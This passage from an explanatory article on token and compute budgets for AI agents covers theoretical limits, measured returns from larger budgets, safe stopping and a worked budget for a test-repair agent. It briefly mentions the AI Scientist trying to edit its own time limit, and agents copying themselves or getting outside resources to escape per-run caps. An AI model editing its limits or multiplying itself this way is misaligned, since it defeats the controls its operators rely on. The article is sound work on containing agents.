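The results also assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and the constructions use an idealised form of attention. With fixed precision and a logarithmic budget, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class whose circuits have no majority gates. It therefore provably can't decide whether most bits in a string are 1s once the string is long enough. These theorems concern how the budget must grow as inputs get longer, so an operator can't use them to determine whether 5,000 tokens are enough for a particular problem.

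### Measured returns from larger budgets

In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues controlled how much a model called s1-32B reasoned. If the model reached its limit, their program inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model had to answer. If the model tried to stop early, the program replaced the marker with the word "Wait". On 30 problems from AIME 2024, the extra reasoning raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 17. The gains flattened out after six replacements, and more could push the model into repetitive loops.

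Repeated attempts also have diminishing returns. RAINFALL's retries, for example, added only about a tenth as many termination proofs as its first attempts had produced. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 83% with five attempts and 97% with ten. But if half the problems in a test are beyond the model, no number of attempts will raise its score above 50%.

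On longer tasks, whether people or AI agents do better can depend on the time limit. In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published results for seven AI research engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The agents used models that are now two years old, so the experts would probably need longer to catch up today, if they could.

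Newer agents can make use of very large token budgets. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. But each further step takes many more tokens. For example, if an agent completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, the first 10 steps take an average of 1 million tokens each, and the next six take an average of 15 million each.

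The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that ran agents more than 21,000 times on nine benchmarks, found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in most comparisons. An operator therefore has to measure how much extra reasoning helps on the actual task, since the point where gains level off in school mathematics is a poor guide to where they level off in a network attack.

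### What a limit leaves open

A limit may stop an agent halfway through an action. Suppose an agent has to move $500 between two accounts and reaches its token limit after taking the money from one but before adding it to the other. The $500 is now missing from both accounts, though the agent would have completed the transfer if it had been allowed to finish.

A short run can also do harm. A command that deletes a company's customer records takes one line, so no reasonable token limit would prevent it. Melo and colleagues likewise say that halting doesn't make a system aligned.

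A limit on each run also fails to bound total computation if the system can start new runs. Suppose each agent can make at most 100 calls to its model but can also launch two copies of itself, each with its own limit of 100. After 20 rounds of copying, there are 2,097,151 agents, which can make about 210 million calls in total. The limit has to cover all the copies together, as Ethereum's gas does. It must also be one the agent can't change, unlike the time limit that the AI Scientist tried to edit.

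Limits are safer when enforced outside the agent's control. The operating system can cap memory and the number of processes for the agent and everything it starts, and the model's provider can cap spending on the account. These caps don't cover resources the agent gets elsewhere, such as a stranger's server, so the operator also has to restrict its access to networks and passwords.

### Stopping safely

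An operator can reduce the damage from interruptions by keeping the agent in or near a state where it is safe to stop. Databases do this for the bank transfer by treating both changes as one unit. If the process stops partway, the database restores the old balances. A program can also write a new version of a file under a temporary name and replace the old file only when the new one is complete. These methods don't work for an email or a payment to an outside company, which the system can't take back.

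Physical systems may have to keep resources in reserve, taking an action only if they can still reach a safe stopping state afterwards. Suppose a drone has 16 minutes of battery left, and its next flight would take five minutes and leave it 12 minutes from home. It would have only 11 minutes of battery for the return, so it should turn back now. Under this rule, the drone can't use its whole battery for its task. The rule also depends on good estimates, since a strong headwind could make the return flight longer than planned.

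Anytime algorithms produce a rough answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run, so we can stop them early and still have an answer. To find the square root of 2, for example, we can start with the range from 1 to 2 and repeatedly keep the half that contains the root. Whenever we stop, we use the middle of the range as the answer. After ten steps, the range is less than 0.001 wide. Muennighoff's program made s1-32B work somewhat like this. It could force the model to answer at any time, but later answers were not guaranteed to be better.

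Some algorithms need to know their time limit from the start. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make them interruptible by running them with limits of 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and so on, and keeping the latest answer. If someone interrupts just before 15 hours, when the 8-hour run is about to finish, the best available answer comes from the 4-hour run. After the first hour, the total time elapsed is never more than four times the length of the last complete run.

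An anytime algorithm is useful only if a partial answer has some value. A driver can still use a delivery route that is 5% longer than the shortest one, but half a proof that a bridge is safe may be worthless.

### A budget for one agent task

Suppose a company wants an agent to repair failing tests in its software. It tries the agent on 100 old cases with a generous limit and records how many calls to the model each repair took:

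| Calls allowed | Cases repaired out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 42 |
| 40 | 61 |
| 80 | 74 |
| 160 | 80 |
| 320 | 82 |

Each call costs $0.10 on average and a repair saves the company $20, so the company, like a planner, can compare the value of more computation with its cost.

Raising the limit from 40 calls to 80 is worthwhile. It gives 13 more repairs, worth $260, and costs at most $156 more, because at most 39 cases use the 40 extra calls.

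Raising the limit from 80 to 160 calls gives only six more repairs, worth $120. The 20 cases that remain unsolved use all 80 extra calls, which costs $160 before counting the extra calls for the six repaired cases. The company should therefore stop at 80. If a repair were worth $50, the six extra repairs would be worth $300 and cost at most $208, so 160 calls would be better. Raising the limit again to 320 would still lose money, because the two additional repairs would be worth $100 and cost at least $288.

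The company then has to make sure that 80 calls really is the limit and that reaching it does no damage:

- A program outside the agent's reach counts the calls. It allows three more at the end, so that the agent can describe what it tried.
- Each call has a limit of 8,000 tokens, each command stops after ten minutes, and the whole run stops after two hours.
- The provider caps spending at $15 per case, including any calls that the agent's scripts make.
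- The agent works on a copy of the code without access to customer data or payment systems. A person reviews each repair before it goes into the real software.

If the agent runs out of calls, the real software is unchanged and a programmer gets the case with the agent's notes. The counting program doesn't restart failed cases automatically. Otherwise, the 18 cases that the agent couldn't repair in 320 calls might keep it running indefinitely, 80 calls at a time.
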